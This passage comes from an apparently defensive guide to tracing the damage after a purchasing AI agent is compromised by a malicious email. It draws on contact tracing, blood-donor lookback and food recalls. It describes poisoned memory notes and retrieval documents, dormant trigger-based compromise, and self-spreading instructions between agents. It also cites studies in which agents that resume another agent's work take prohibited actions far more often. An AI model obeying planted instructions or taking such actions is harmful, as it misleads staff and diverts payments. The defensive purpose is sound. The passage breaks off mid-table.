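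They used a much longer window to find out who had infected the patient. Incubation takes about five days on average and no more than 12.5 days in 95% of cases, so they looked back 14 days to leave a margin. An agent's operator should likewise look further back for the source than for suspect outputs, because a malicious email may have reached the agent long before the first bad output.

Investigators who start the window too late may not notice the mistake, because they only find evidence inside the window. *Contact Tracing Assessment of COVID-19 Transmission Dynamics in Taiwan* found that most transmission occurred very early in the illness or even before symptoms. But the study had not fully examined the contacts people had before symptoms, so it may have underestimated early transmission. It endorsed starting four days before onset, which it attributes to the World Health Organization.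 If the purchasing company only examines items from day 18 onwards, its earliest bad item will always date from day 18 or later, and the choice will seem right even if the contamination began earlier.

Two days would be wrong for many other diseases. *Asymptomatic and presymptomatic transmission of SARS-CoV-2*, a systematic review, notes that Ebola does not appear to spread before symptoms, and that infectiousness in the original SARS peaked seven to ten days after they began. For influenza, by contrast, tracing has to reach back before symptoms. *Onset and window of SARS-CoV-2 infectiousness and temporal correlation with symptom onset* notes that even COVID-19 policy had relied on models with scarce evidence behind them. That study enrolled several hundred contacts of infected people to measure live virus day by day. The purchasing company has one agent and no such data, so any fixed number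 of days it subtracted from day 18 would be a guess. This is another reason to anchor the start of the window to a test.

### Twelve months before the last negative test

Blood services base the start of the window on a donor's last negative test, but they allow for that test being wrong. When a regular donor turns out to have HIV or hepatitis C, US rules require the blood centre to look back at earlier donations and identify blood it collected in the 12 months before the donor's most recent negative screening tests. These rules are in sections 610.46 and 610.47 of title 21, as published in eCFR, the government's online edition of federal regulations.

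If a donor tests negative in June 2025 and positive in June 2026, the suspect donations go back to June 2024, 12 months before the negative test. If the donor's blood contains the virus but no antibodies yet, which suggests a recent infection, the 12 months can instead be counted back from the positive test, to June 2025. The centre uses whichever period is shorter. It has three calendar days after the positive result to review its records, quarantine the units that are still in date and tell the hospitals that received them.

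The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) explained why it chose 12 months when it issued the rules, in *Current Good Manufacturing Practice for Blood and Blood Components* (2007). One commenter had asked for three months, to match guidance from 1995. FDA refused because newer data showed that the virus can appear in a donor's blood, disappear and come back for a variable time before tests detect it consistently. It also declined to offer a possibly shorter period based on the last negative test for the virus itself, partly because nobody had established the right length and partly to keep the procedure simple. A simple rule is probably more useful than an exact one to a blood centre that has three days to act.

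For an agent, the equivalent window starts at the last clean check, minus the longest time a compromise could have gone on without that check revealing it. The day-12 snapshot checks the agent's memory. If the agent had last saved notes on day 9, the snapshot would contain nothing newer, so the window should start on day 10 and the list would grow to 840 items. A poisoned document in the shared store is a worse problem, because the agent could follow it for months without saving any of it to memory. Subtracting a fixed number of days can't correct for that, so the company has to find a separate clean point for the store. FDA had years of donor data to support its 12 months, but an operator has to work out how long a compromise could stay hidden by looking at how the agent is built.

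### How much a clean item proves

The company can also try to move the start of the window later by checking items from the uncertain days. Day 15 is a good first check because it divides the six possible start days in half. The agent was already compromised that day if the compromise began on day 13, 14 or 15, but still sound if it began on day 16, 17 or 18. The chance that it was compromised by day 15 is therefore 50% before any checks.

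Now suppose that staff pick five items from day 15 at random and all five are clean. A sound agent would always give this result. A compromised agent shows visible damage in 20% of its outputs, so each item has an 80% chance of looking clean, and all five do so with probability 0.8⁵, or about 0.33. Bayes' rule combines these figures with the starting chance of 50%. For *n* clean items, the chance that the agent was nevertheless compromised by day 15 is

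(0.5 × 0.8ⁿ) ÷ (0.5 × 0.8ⁿ + 0.5 × 1)

With five items this is 0.164 ÷ 0.664, or about 25%. To get below 5% the company needs 14.

| Clean items from day 15 | Chance of compromise by day 15 if 20% of bad-period outputs show damage | The same if only 5% do |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 5 | 25% | 44% |
| 13 | 5.2% | 34% |
| 14 | 4.2% | 33% |
| 40 (the whole day) | below 0.1% | 11% |

If 14 items are checked and all are clean, the company could move the start of the window to day 16, leaving 600 items in it. Checking the 14 takes three and a half hours, compared with 30 hours for everything from days 13 to 15. The remaining risk of about 4% may be acceptable for some items, but probably not for messages that trigger payments.

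The calculation depends on the 20% figure, which the company can only estimate, for example from the share of visibly bad items after day 18. An attacker who wants to stay hidden will keep the share low. At 5%, even a check of the entire day leaves an 11% chance that the agent was already compromised. The calculation also assumes that the items are independent, but fourteen summaries that all repeat the same offer are closer to one piece of evidence than to fourteen. Finally, it assumes that checkers recognise damage when they see it.

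But if even one item from day 15 is bad, the agent was compromised by that day, and the company can check days 13 and 14 next.

### Compromise that comes and goes

Some compromises have no effect for long stretches. The agent's memory might contain an instruction to replace the bank account only on orders above $10,000, or only for one supplier. Until such an order arrives, the agent works normally, and a summary it writes in that time may be sound. But clean outputs from that period don't show that the compromise started later.

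Suppose that a compromised agent has an even chance of doing nothing wrong on a given day. Fourteen clean items from day 15 then lower the chance of compromise by that day only to 34%, and no number of further clean items brings it below a third, so checking more of them is of little use. The company should instead search the earlier days for items that resemble the bad summary of day 18 in supplier, kind of request or amount. If none of the day-15 items matches, the company can learn nothing from that day about such a trigger.

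Meat inspectors face a similar problem. FSIS warns that *Listeria* works its way out of equipment after about three hours, so a plant that makes an unusually small lot on the day of a test may give the inspector an unrepresentative sample. A short trial of a suspended agent with a few harmless orders may also be unrepresentative. Reading the agent's memory is better because a dormant instruction is visible there even when it has no effect, although an attacker can word it to resemble an ordinary note.

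Intermittent compromise is a different problem from a dormant trigger. A thief may use a stolen key on day 18 and not again until day 26. Even if day 22 looks clean, the company should keep the days in between in the window unless something happened on day 22 that would have ended the compromise, such as replacing the key. The FDA made the same judgement about HIV, where an infected donor can test negative between two episodes.

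### An end date for each channel

The purchasing agent wrote its last item on day 30, provided that no thief still has its key and no sub-agent is still running. But people and programs keep reading the items it left behind. Suppose the agent saved the false account number to the shared retrieval store, another agent found it there on day 33, and the company deleted it on day 34. What the second agent wrote on day 33 is suspect, even though the purchasing agent had been off for three days.

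For people, isolation is a reasonable end. As the legal news site JD Supra reported, CDC at one point shortened its definition of a close contact so that the period ended when the patient went into isolation. Previously it had lasted until the patient met the criteria for leaving home isolation. An isolated patient meets hardly anyone, but an agent's documents do not stop circulating when the agent stops. So the company has to set an end date for each channel separately:

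| Channel | How a bad item stays active | When the window ends |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mail to buying staff | Buyers reopen old summaries to copy details | When the company has withdrawn the message, or at the last recorded reading before that |
| Tickets | Staff search closed tickets for earlier prices and accounts | When someone corrects or removes the entry |
| Messages to the two other agents | Each agent may have saved the content in its own memory | When the company has cleaned that agent's memory too |
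| Shared retrieval store | Any agent's search may return the document | When it is gone from both the store and the search index |
| Settings and scheduled tasks | They take effect without anyone reading them | When someone reverses them |
| Keys | A thief can go on acting under the agent's name | When the company revokes them |

If the logs show that nobody opened a message after day 21, the exposure from it ended on day 21, even if the company didn't delete it until day 34. Without such logs, the company has to assume someone might have read it on any day up to the deletion.

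FDA's rules separate removing an item from dealing with the people who have already used it. Blood centres quarantine only units that are still in date, since nobody should be transfusing expired ones, but they must also identify the expired units so that hospitals can tell the patients who received them. Similarly, FSIS's current directive advises against a recall when a product is long past its usable shelf life, but its committee considers a public health alert if consumers may still have the meat at home, such as in a freezer. A buyer's private spreadsheet poses the same problem in the purchasing case, because deleting the summary will not change an account number that somebody copied into the spreadsheet on day 19.

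### When to reopen the window

When the company sets a window, it should write down the assumptions behind it so that staff recognise evidence that the window is wrong. The clearest evidence is a confirmed bad item from before the window's start. If a ticket from day 11 turns out to contain the false account number, the check that found the day 12 snapshot clean either missed the compromise or never tested for it. The company should then go back to the previous clean point, because moving the start only to day 11 would repeat the mistake of relying on the first known bad output. If the previous clean point is a snapshot from the end of day 5, the window starts on day 6 and the list grows by 280 items to 1,000.

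Staff should also reconsider the window if they find an earlier copy of the malicious email, even if nobody has yet found a bad output from that time. The same applies if they find a key or account that was missing from the original list, because it has its own clean point. If they work out what triggered the bad behaviour, they should go back to any days they excluded because samples were clean and search them again, this time checking only items that meet the trigger condition.

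Late signs also help set the end of the window. If the false account number appears in a new payment order on day 40, a channel the company considered closed is still open, or there is one it never listed. In its 2010 directive, FSIS told staff to keep a recall open while data indicated that people were still falling ill from product on the market, and to consider asking the firm to widen it if other products were causing illness. The purchasing company can do something similar by keeping a search for the false account number running in the payment system for as long as suppliers might still send invoices from that month, which takes almost no effort.

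## Tracing outputs as a recall traces products

The purchasing company now has a window and a list of 720 suspect items. Next it has to find out where each item went and what people or programs made from it. Food companies do the same when they discover a contaminated batch, and governments have spent more than 20 years working out which records this requires. An agent's operator can borrow most of the method. It can also learn from the recalls that went badly, because many agents' records have the same gaps.

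### One step back, one step forward

The simplest tracing rule, often called one-up, one-down tracing, requires a business to know only its immediate neighbours in the supply chain. Article 18 of the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EC) No 178/2002* (2002) sets this rule in the European Union. A bakery must be able to identify whoever supplied its flour and the other businesses that bought its bread, and must give the authorities this information on demand. It does not have to know which farm grew the wheat or, as the European Commission (2016) explains in its guidance, which consumers bought the bread. If every business keeps such records, investigators can follow a product along the whole chain by asking one company after another.

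Traceability is weakest inside each business, because Article 18 does not expressly require a company to link what came in with what went out, or to record how it split and combined batches. A bakery that pours flour from three mills into one silo can name all three mills and all its customers. But if one mill's flour is contaminated, the bakery can't tell which customers got bread made with it, so it has to recall all the bread. The European Commission points out that internal records would make withdrawals more accurate, but leaves each business to decide whether to keep them.

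The purchasing company is in the same position as the bakery, because no record links the bad summary a buyer received to the payment orders the buyer then entered. The Commission also warns that invoices were not enough to trace goods in past food crises, because the goods might have been stored somewhere else. Similarly, a ticket's "assigned to" field shows who was responsible for it, but not who opened it and copied the bank details.

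### The US rule and its lot codes

Before 2011, American food companies other than farms and restaurants had a similar one-step duty, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Food and Drug Administration's Food Traceability Rule* (2026). Section 204 of the 2011 Food Safety Modernization Act (FSMA) directed FDA to require better records for high-risk foods, and FDA issued the rule in 2022. It covers shell eggs, nut butters, and some fresh-cut produce, soft cheeses and seafood. FDA estimated that it would apply to more than 323,000 domestic businesses.

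The rule names *critical tracking events*, the points where a company has to make a record: harvesting, cooling, initial packing, the first landing of seafood, shipping, receiving, and transformation, such as cutting or mixing. At each event, the company records *key data elements*, including what the food was, how much there was, and where it came from or went. A *traceability lot code* links these records. An official explained at FDA's public meeting *Challenges and Solutions in Lot Level Food Traceability* (2026) that a company can assign or change this code only at a few points, mainly initial packing and transformation. At all other points, companies must pass the code on unchanged, along with the *lot code source*, the place where a company assigned it.

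Suppose a packer assigns a code to cases of lettuce. Two distributors handle the cases and keep the same code in their records. A salad plant mixes this lettuce with other lots, so it assigns a new code and records which old ones went in. If people who ate the salad fall ill, the restaurant's records give the new code and the salad plant's location. Investigators can go straight to the plant, and from there to the packer, without questioning the distributors in between.

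The FDA can demand the records within 24 hours, or within another reasonable time that it agrees to, and can ask for them as a sortable spreadsheet. Companies therefore have to organise their records beforehand, because a firm with the right information in 40 filing cabinets would probably miss the deadline.

Companies do not have to comply with the rule until 20 July 2028, 30 months after the original date of 20 January 2026. FDA proposed the delay in August 2025, and Congress then told it not to enforce the rule before then, according to an FDA notice in the Federal Register (2026). FDA explained that even the few firms that were nearly ready depended on accurate data from partners who might not be ready. An agent's operator would have the same difficulty, because it could put a code on everything the agent sends and still lose track of an output if the receiving system drops the code.

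Marler (2026) criticizes the delay in *The Traceability Rule dies or lives on Dec. 11*, arguing that the lot code is the only part of the rule that makes a trace faster. He points to a summer 2026 outbreak of the parasite *Cyclospora* that sickened more than 20,000 people and that investigators linked to lettuce served at Taco Bell. The trace took weeks, and he thinks much of that time was lost because records between packer and restaurant probably lacked a matching code. Marler has an interest in the matter because he is a lawyer for many of the victims, but an older government test also supports the importance of lot codes.

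### A run as the lot

For an agent, the natural lot is a *run* (or session), meaning one stretch of work with one context. Everything the agent writes in a run can draw on the same instructions, notes and documents, much as food from one batch shares its ingredients. The parts of the food rule then translate as follows:

| Food rule | Agent's counterpart | Purchasing example |
| --- | --- | --- |
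| Initial packing, where the lot gets its code | The start of a run | The software assigns the code 18-0412 |
| Shipping | The agent sends or writes an item | The code goes into the email's header, and the log records recipient and time |
| Receiving | A person or program opens or stores the item | The ticket system keeps the code in its own field |
| Transformation | Someone makes a new item from it | A payment order gets a new code and lists 18-0412 as a source |
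| 24-hour request | A search that staff have prepared and tried | All items with code 18-0412, their recipients, and whatever lists it as a source |

The software around the agent should assign the code, because a hijacked model could write a false one. The code also has to stay attached to the item as it moves between systems. Many agent logs already contain a run identifier, but an identifier stored only in the agent's log is of little use for a forward trace, because investigators can't search the ticket or payment system for it.

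Transformation is the hardest row to put into practice because whoever makes the new item must record its sources. When one agent writes a report from another's messages, software can record the sources automatically. A buyer who copies an account number by hand will not record where it came from unless the payment form has a required field for it.

### What smaller lots save and cost

Lot sizes in the food industry vary widely. According to the USDA Economic Research Service's *Traceability in the U.S. Food Supply*, some producers can trace a product to the minute they made it, while others can trace it only to the area that one grain elevator serves. A company with smaller lots has less to recall, provided it can tell which lots are bad.

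Suppose the purchasing agent does eight runs a day and produces five items in each, so the 720 items come from 144 runs. Suppose the false account number came from a note in memory and, according to the records, 13 runs on nine different days loaded that note. Checking an item still takes 15 minutes.

| | One lot a day | One lot a run |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Lots in the window | 18 | 144 |
| Lots in which the agent loaded the note | 9 | 13 |
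| Items to check | 360 | 65 |
| Hours of checking | 90 | About 16 |

The day lots do badly because one bad run makes a whole day suspect, so even uncommon bad runs can make many days suspect. If 13 bad runs fall at random among 18 days of eight runs each, they affect nine or ten days on average, more than half the window.

Smaller lots only help if the records show what each run used. If the company does not know which runs loaded the note, any run after the note appeared could be bad, and dividing the work into 144 lots does not narrow the search. Each lot code should therefore link to a list of the notes and documents the agent loaded, with their versions. Even then, the list only shows that the 65 items were exposed to the note, and someone still has to check them for contamination.

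Small lots are expensive to handle in a warehouse. Some distribution centres told FDA that they would have to scan every case, because pallets arrive with mixed lots and workers mix them further on the shelves. FDA's *Identifying Additional Flexibilities for Satisfying the Food Traceability Rule's Lot-Level Tracking Requirement* discusses letting them instead record a range of possible lot codes, or the codes they infer from the order in which staff pick the boxes. A range is much better than nothing, but the number of possible lots can multiply with each step back through the supply chain. If a delivery lists three possible lots, and each of those came from a delivery that also lists three, investigators may have nine candidates after two steps.

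An agent's software can easily attach a code to each run, so operators have little reason to use ranges for what the agent itself writes. The harder work comes later, in changing every receiving system to store the code. FDA describes a related difficulty with "eaches", single items that a distributor takes out of a case, because the code is often only on the case. Similarly, when somebody copies an account number from an email into a payment order, the code stays in the email's header.

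### Five complete traces out of 40

In 2007, the Office of Inspector General at the US Department of Health and Human Services tested how well the one-step records worked. Its report, *Traceability in the Food Supply Chain* (2009), describes how staff bought 40 products, including eggs, flour, tomatoes and bottled water, in four metropolitan areas. They asked each shop where its product had come from, then asked that supplier the same question, and continued back towards the farm or the border.

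They traced five of the 40 products through every stage. For 31 they could identify only the businesses that had probably handled the product, and for the other four they could not identify even those. Three of the five they traced were cartons of eggs, which were easier to trace because the chain had only a farm and a shop. The office cautions that its results do not apply to the whole food supply.

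Missing lot records were the main cause. None of the 21 retailers interviewed kept lot information, nor did 30 of the 44 distributors, wholesalers and storage businesses, because the law did not require it. They could only estimate which deliveries might have included the product. According to the HHS Office of Inspector General, such an estimate could include businesses that had never handled the product and omit some that had. For an agent, the equivalent is a ticket system that records the service account and the date but not the run, so responders have to include every ticket from around that date.

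Mixing made tracing even harder. Of 37 businesses that bought directly from farms, 15 mixed produce from more than ten farms, and almost half of those 15 used at least 100. For one bag of flour, the storage business had to list every farm that had delivered wheat in the previous harvest season. One manager estimated that contaminated grain from a single farm could put millions of bags at risk.

A weekly report that another agent compiles from 100 summaries without listing them has the same problem as the flour bag. If one summary is bad, every report from that period is suspect. Some food records will still have this gap under the new rule, because Congress let businesses that mix certain raw farm products keep only one-step records. Operators of agents have no similar reason to leave out sources, since software can list 100 as easily as two.

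In each of the four complete failures, at least one business in the chain gave no information about its sources. Any trace that goes from one business to the next can fail this way. If each business has a 90% chance of answering properly, a trace through five of them succeeds only 59% of the time (0.9⁵). When a lot code leads directly to its source, fewer businesses have to answer.

The records were also less complete for recipients than for suppliers, and tracing recipients matters most after an agent's compromise. Of the 118 businesses that had to keep records, 52% failed to give complete details of their recipients, compared with 20% for suppliers. An operator should test forward tracing separately, even if staff can find where an item came from.

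### One ingredient in thousands of products

Peanut Corporation of America was a small company whose plant in Blakely, Georgia, made peanut butter and peanut paste that other manufacturers used in crackers, biscuits, sweets, ice cream and pet food. In the winter of 2008–09, investigators linked the plant to a *Salmonella* outbreak that sickened more than 700 people and may have contributed to nine deaths. The company first recalled 21 lots of peanut butter in January 2009. Within about two weeks, the recall covered everything the plant had processed since January 2007. It eventually covered more than 3,900 products from over 200 companies.

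The size of the recall depended on how many recipes used the paste and had little to do with how much the plant produced. Each manufacturer had to check its own ingredient records to find out how many of its recipes used the paste, and some of their customers then had to do the same.

The equivalent of the peanut paste in an agent's work would be a record that many other items draw on, such as a supplier's entry in the shared retrieval store. If the purchasing agent writes a false account number there, the number may end up in payment templates, letters and reports from all three agents. That entry could easily do more damage than hundreds of summaries that a single buyer read and forgot. Responders should therefore check shared records before ordinary messages, even though there are far fewer of them.

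The peanut company had also sent customers certificates showing clean test results for products that had failed testing or had never been tested, and a federal jury later convicted its chief executive of fraud. If the purchasing agent marked an account number as "verified", responders should disregard that label until they have checked the number with the supplier.

### Tomatoes before peppers

Even a good trace fails if it starts from the wrong product. In the spring and summer of 2008, more than 1,400 people in the United States fell ill with *Salmonella* Saintpaul, a rare type. Early interviews showed that patients had eaten raw tomatoes more often than healthy people had. In June, the FDA warned consumers nationwide against several kinds of tomato, and shops and restaurants withdrew them. But people kept falling ill, and the tomato records did not lead to a common source.

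Later studies of people who had eaten at the same restaurants pointed to jalapeño peppers. In July, the FDA found the outbreak strain on a jalapeño at a distributor in Texas, and then on a serrano pepper and in irrigation water at a farm in Mexico. Investigators concluded that peppers were the main cause, although they could not rule out tomatoes early in the outbreak. People often eat tomatoes and peppers together in salsa, and they remember the tomatoes more easily than a little chopped pepper.

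A backward trace from an agent's bad outputs can go wrong for the same reason. The trace entry for the bad summary of day 18 shows that the supplier's name came from ticket 5120, so the ticket is an obvious suspect. Suppose that the agent used this ticket in 22 of its 144 runs, and that six of those 22 produced a bad item, compared with only two of the other 122. The ticket looks guilty until somebody separates the runs that also loaded the false note:

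| What the agent used | Runs | Runs with a bad item |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ticket and note | 10 | 6 |
| Ticket only | 12 | 0 |
| Note only | 3 | 2 |
| Neither | 119 | 0 |

Runs that used the note did harm even without the ticket, while runs that used only the ticket did none. The groups are small, so staff should also read the note before concluding that it is the cause. If the company had only deleted the ticket and traced whatever used it, it would have left the real cause in memory and missed the three runs that used only the note. If bad items keep appearing after staff remove a suspected source, or the traces do not meet at a common point, staff should consider that they have the wrong source.

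### Mock recalls and effectiveness checks

A *mock recall* is a rehearsal in which a company picks a product that has nothing wrong with it and tries to find all of it as quickly as possible. The HHS Office of Inspector General recommended that FDA encourage the practice.

FDA ran a similar exercise with 15 volunteer companies in March 2026, using a simulated records request with a 24-hour limit (FDA, 2026). Most answered in time, but only 40% of the participants' records had the properly assigned lot code at every tracking event, and only 27% had the complete lot code source, according to Food Safety Magazine's *FDA Traceability Rule Readiness Exercises Reveal Supply Chain Coordination Matters More* (2026). Companies that volunteer are probably better prepared than average, so the industry as a whole may do worse. A rehearsal should therefore check whether the answer is right as well as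 how quickly it arrives.

The purchasing company could rehearse a trace by putting a made-up product name into a harmless test offer and letting the agent process it as usual. A week later, staff who do not know where the name went would try to find every copy using only the lot codes and logs. A text search for the name would then show whether they missed any (a later section covers how to estimate what a real trace missed). Rehearsing before day 30 is likely to reveal mundane problems in time to fix them, such as a log that only one absent colleague can open.

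In an *effectiveness check*, a company that has started a real recall asks the businesses that received the product whether they got the notice and acted on it. FDA's recall regulations provide for five levels of check, from contacting all recipients, to 10% or 2% of them, to none. Those percentages suit a manufacturer with thousands of customers. The purchasing agent wrote to only 35 employees, and 2% of 35 is less than one person, so the company should contact all of them.

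Staff should ask each employee what they did with the summary, because someone who saw the warning may still have a spreadsheet that contains the false account number. They should also directly inspect the memory of the two other agents that received messages, since a contaminated agent's answers may be unreliable. An effectiveness check covers only the recipients on the list. If a buyer forwarded the summary to a colleague and nobody recorded it, the colleague will never get a call.

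### Mass balance, and why text does not balance

Another test, the *mass balance*, can reveal that recipients are missing from a food company's list. The company compares the amount of a lot it made with the amount it can account for. If a plant made 1,000 kg of peanut paste, shipped 870 kg, has 100 kg in stock and threw away 20 kg, then 10 kg are missing. The company has to keep looking, although the test does not show where the missing paste went.

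The test works because food gets used up. A kilogram of paste that goes into crackers cannot also go into ice cream. Text, however, can be copied without using up the original. A buyer can paste the account number from the bad summary into four payment orders and forward the email to three colleagues, and the summary in the mailbox will not change. The company therefore has no total against which to check the copies it has found.

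A false account number is also as dangerous in the tenth document as it was in the first, while a small amount of contaminated paste may become harmless when a manufacturer roasts it or mixes it into a large batch. But the purchasing company can at least search for the number, whereas no food company can search its customers' kitchens.

Staff can still reconcile deliveries by comparing the agent's log with the receivers' logs, and they can reconcile money too. The purchasing company can ask the real supplier how much of the money due to it in the window has not arrived. If the supplier is short by $70,000 and the four known payment orders total only $52,000, then the other $18,000 went somewhere else or was never paid, and staff should look for a fifth order.

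## Tracing other agents and people as contacts

Unlike a recalled jar of peanut butter, a contaminated agent can spread the problem further. The two other agents that received the purchasing agent's messages may have saved the false account number and begun sending it out themselves, so the company has to treat them as possible new sources. Contact tracing, which is used to track the spread of disease, can help the company decide which agents and people to check first and how far to follow the outputs. It also failed in several well-documented ways during the COVID-19 pandemic, and an agent's operator could repeat most of those failures.

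### From one case to the next

In a guideline for any infectious disease, WHO (2024) defines a contact as an exposure to an infected person or a contaminated environment, during a given period and in a manner that makes transmission likely. Tracers need a more concrete definition for a particular disease. Under WHO's *COVID-19 outbreak toolbox*, people counted as contacts if, during the infectious period, they had spent at least 15 minutes face to face with a patient within one metre, touched the patient, or cared for the patient without protective equipment.

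The rest of the procedure follows from the definition:

| Step | In an outbreak | At the purchasing company |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Define a contact | For example, 15 minutes within one metre | A person who opened an item from the window, or an agent that had one in its context |
| List the contacts | Interview the patient and check records | Search the mail, ticket and message logs, and ask recipients whether they forwarded anything |
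| Rank them | People at high risk, or likely to infect many others, come first | Pending payments and stored copies come first |
| Notify them | Explain the disease and what to do if symptoms appear | Name the supplier and the false account number, and say what to stop |
| Follow up | Check on them until the incubation period ends, which takes 21 days for Ebola | Inspect memory and new outputs until every scheduled job has run at least once |
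| Trace onward | A contact who tests positive becomes a case with contacts of their own | Outputs of a contaminated agent or person join the list |

The length of the follow-up period matters because an agent may do some tasks only rarely. If one of the other agents compiles a payments file once a month, a week of clean outputs from it is weak evidence that it is uncontaminated.

Health services have used this procedure for decades, but the evidence on how best to carry it out is weak. WHO favours in-depth interviews over brief ones, regular checks by health workers over self-reporting, and testing contacts over only tracing them. It rates the certainty of the evidence for all three as very low.

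WHO also describes a trade-off in how strictly to define a contact. A sensitive definition catches nearly everyone who is infected, along with many who are not. A specific one saves work but misses some infected people, who may then infect others. The purchasing company could count everyone who received an item from the window (35 employees and two agents) or only those who opened one. The narrower definition is better if the mail system records openings; otherwise, the company has to use the broader one.

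### Reading, acting and storing

How urgently a contact needs checking depends partly on what it did with the bad output. A buyer who only read the false account number has probably forgotten it, but one who acted on it has created something new, such as a payment order. If somebody stored the number in an agent's memory or a spreadsheet, it may be used again next month.

WHO prioritizes contacts who are likely to fall seriously ill or to infect others. By that standard, the company should begin with the four payment orders, because the bank may carry them out the next morning. It should then check the two agents' memories. Employees who read a summary and did nothing with it can wait a day.

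The danger of an agent's stored copy also depends on which file it is in. In *Mind Viruses*, Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026) passed self-spreading instructions along chains of agents that met in pairs. The software wiped each agent's conversation after a meeting, so only saved files survived. Agents that had saved the instructions in a file that their software loads at every start infected the next agent in 55% of attempts. The rate was 17% for agents that had saved them in other files, mostly because those agents did not bring the instructions up again. Responders should therefore first check the files that an agent loads automatically.

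Agents that took over unfinished work from the compromised agent also deserve a high rank, because an agent that behaves well on its own tasks may not be safe with a task it inherited. Wu, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems*, tested four model set-ups on 20 scenarios in which an agent could take a prohibited action. The agents took it 0 to 5% of the time on normal tasks, but 40 to 95% of the time when they resumed another agent's work with the harmful step already under way. The rates for resumed work were 5 to 45 percentage points higher than when a user asked for the same harm directly. The unsafe work was synthetic, and the experiment did not follow it to a third agent.

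Notifying an agent takes more care than notifying a person, because the notice becomes part of the agent's context. If the notice quotes the malicious email, the quotation may steer the agent. The company should identify the false account number as false, leave out the email, and have a person inspect the agent's files. A general warning may also help. In Papadopoulos and colleagues' experiments, adding a paragraph about self-spreading ideas to an agent's standing instructions prevented nearly all infections, and some of the warned agents persuaded infected ones to remove the instructions that had infected them. But a false account number is not a self-spreading idea, so such a warning might do nothing against it.

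### Attack rate and reproduction number

The *secondary attack rate* is the share of an infected person's contacts who become infected. The equivalent for a compromised agent is the share of exposed items, people or agents that turn out to be contaminated. In the purchasing example, four of the 35 exposed employees copied the false number, so the attack rate is about 11%. The rate depends heavily on how contacts are defined. If only ten of the 35 received a summary that contained the number, the rate among those ten is 40%.

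The *reproduction number*, *R*, is the average number of others that each infected person infects. An outbreak tends to grow while *R* is above 1 and to die out when it is below 1. For outputs, *R* is the average number of contaminated items that people and programs make directly from one contaminated item. If they make *n* items from each output, and bad content passes into each new item with probability *p*, then

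*R* = *n* × *p*

Either factor can be large. A supplier's entry in the shared store may feed hundreds of items. A message to a program that copies every field has few readers, but its attack rate is near 100%. The company should estimate both factors separately for each channel, because an average across buyers and automatic copying would not describe either accurately.

### Thirty-nine exposed items

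Suppose one of the agent's outputs is bad. People and programs make three items from it, then three from each of those, and so on for three hops. Each item made from a bad one has a 30% chance of picking up the bad content.

| Hop | Exposed items | Chance that a given item is contaminated | Expected contaminated items |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 3 | 30% | 0.9 |
| 2 | 9 | 9% | 0.81 |
| 3 | 27 | 2.7% | 0.729 |
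| Total | 39 | | About 2.4 |

Most of the exposed items are at the third hop, where fewer than 3% are contaminated. Checking all 39 at 15 minutes each would take almost ten hours.

Testing at each hop before going on is much quicker. An item made only from clean items cannot contain this contamination, so the company needs to follow only the items that fail the check. It checks three items at the first hop, an average of 2.7 at the second (three for each of the 0.9 items contaminated at the first) and 2.43 at the third. That makes about eight checks, or two hours, and with a perfect check the company finds the same 2.4 contaminated items. In 34% of cases (0.7³), all three items at the first hop are clean and the trace ends there.

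The drawback of testing hop by hop is that missing one contaminated item hides everything made from it. A checker that recognises only 80% of contaminated items finds 80% of the contamination if it checks all 39 items, but 66% if it tests hop by hop. So the first hop should get the most careful checks, such as calling the supplier to confirm the account number instead of judging whether a summary looks right.

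The example also shows why a fixed depth is a poor rule. Here *R* is 3 × 0.3 = 0.9, so the expected contamination shrinks by only a tenth at each hop. Over unlimited hops it adds up to 0.9 ÷ (1 − 0.9) = 9 items, and the first three hops contain only about 27% of them. If bad content spread 10% of the time, *R* would be 0.3 and three hops would contain 97% of the total. At 40%, *R* would be 1.2 and contamination would on average grow with each hop until no new items were left.

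The company won't know *R* at the start, but it can estimate it from the results of checking the first hops. It should follow each contaminated branch until the checks find no more contamination, however many hops that takes. For branches that trigger payments, it should immediately list and hold everything downstream, then test it, because a payment may go out while someone is still checking the first hop. The count of 39 also depends on each recorded link being real, and dependency graphs often contain false links.

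### Working back to a shared source

A forward trace from the bad summary of day 18 finds only what people and programs made from it. If the company traces back to the false note in the agent's memory and then forward from there, it also finds the 12 other runs that loaded the note, seven of which produced a bad item. It can trace back one step further, to the email that led the agent to save the note, and check whether either of the other agents read that email.

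Epidemiologists call this *backward tracing*. WHO treats contact tracing as forward only and puts the search for a source under the investigation of each case, but the search can greatly enlarge the list of contacts. Endo, Leclerc and colleagues (2021), in *Implication of backward contact tracing in the presence of overdispersed transmission*, worked out by how much. Their argument starts from the fact that people who infect many others account for a large share of all infections. If tracers pick any patient and find the person who infected them, that person is therefore likely to have infected an unusually large number of people. On average the number is

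1 + *R*(1 + 1/*k*)

where *k* measures how evenly infected people share the spreading. A small *k* means that a few people cause most of it. With *R* at 1.2 and *k* at 0.2, the source has infected 8.2 people on average, compared with 1.2 for a randomly chosen patient. Across values that were plausible for COVID-19, Endo and colleagues found that the source had caused 3 to 10 times as many infections as a random case. Adding backward tracing typically prevented two to three times as many later cases as forward tracing alone.

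These results come from a model in which tracers have a 50% or 80% chance of finding the source. Field results were more mixed. In Belgium, Raymenants, Geenen and colleagues (2022, *Empirical evidence on the efficiency of backward contact tracing in COVID-19*) started the tracing window five days earlier than usual and found 42% more cases among direct contacts, although they found them later. A Dutch pilot (*The value of manual backward contact tracing to control COVID-19 in practice*) found that backward tracing added no value. Fraser, Hughes and colleagues (2024, *Letter to the editor*) replied that the pilot ran during an almost total lockdown, and that the health service had already listed more than half of the suspected sources as confirmed cases. They expect backward tracing to work best on undetected chains of infection.

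These health services rely on patients to remember where they were a week ago, but an agent's operator can have a retrieval store log every agent that opens a document. With that log, the operator can find the other readers of a poisoned document in one search. Without it, the operator has to search each agent's memory for the document's content, which will miss agents that used the document but saved nothing.

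### Measured spread between AI agents

Several research groups have directly measured attack rates and reproduction numbers for AI agents. The most detailed figures come from *Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026), which simulated groups of people who each had a personal assistant with a private memory. The assistants could not contact one another and were connected only by the ordinary files their users exchanged, such as reports and notes. The researchers planted self-spreading instructions in one file and checked whether assistants saved them to memory and wrote them into new files.

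They ran 36 small simulations with 3 to 12 assistants each, then three larger ones with 30 assistants and three planted files:

| Model | Attack rate per contaminated file read | Assistants affected, small groups | Assistants affected, groups of 30 | Early *R*, groups of 30 |
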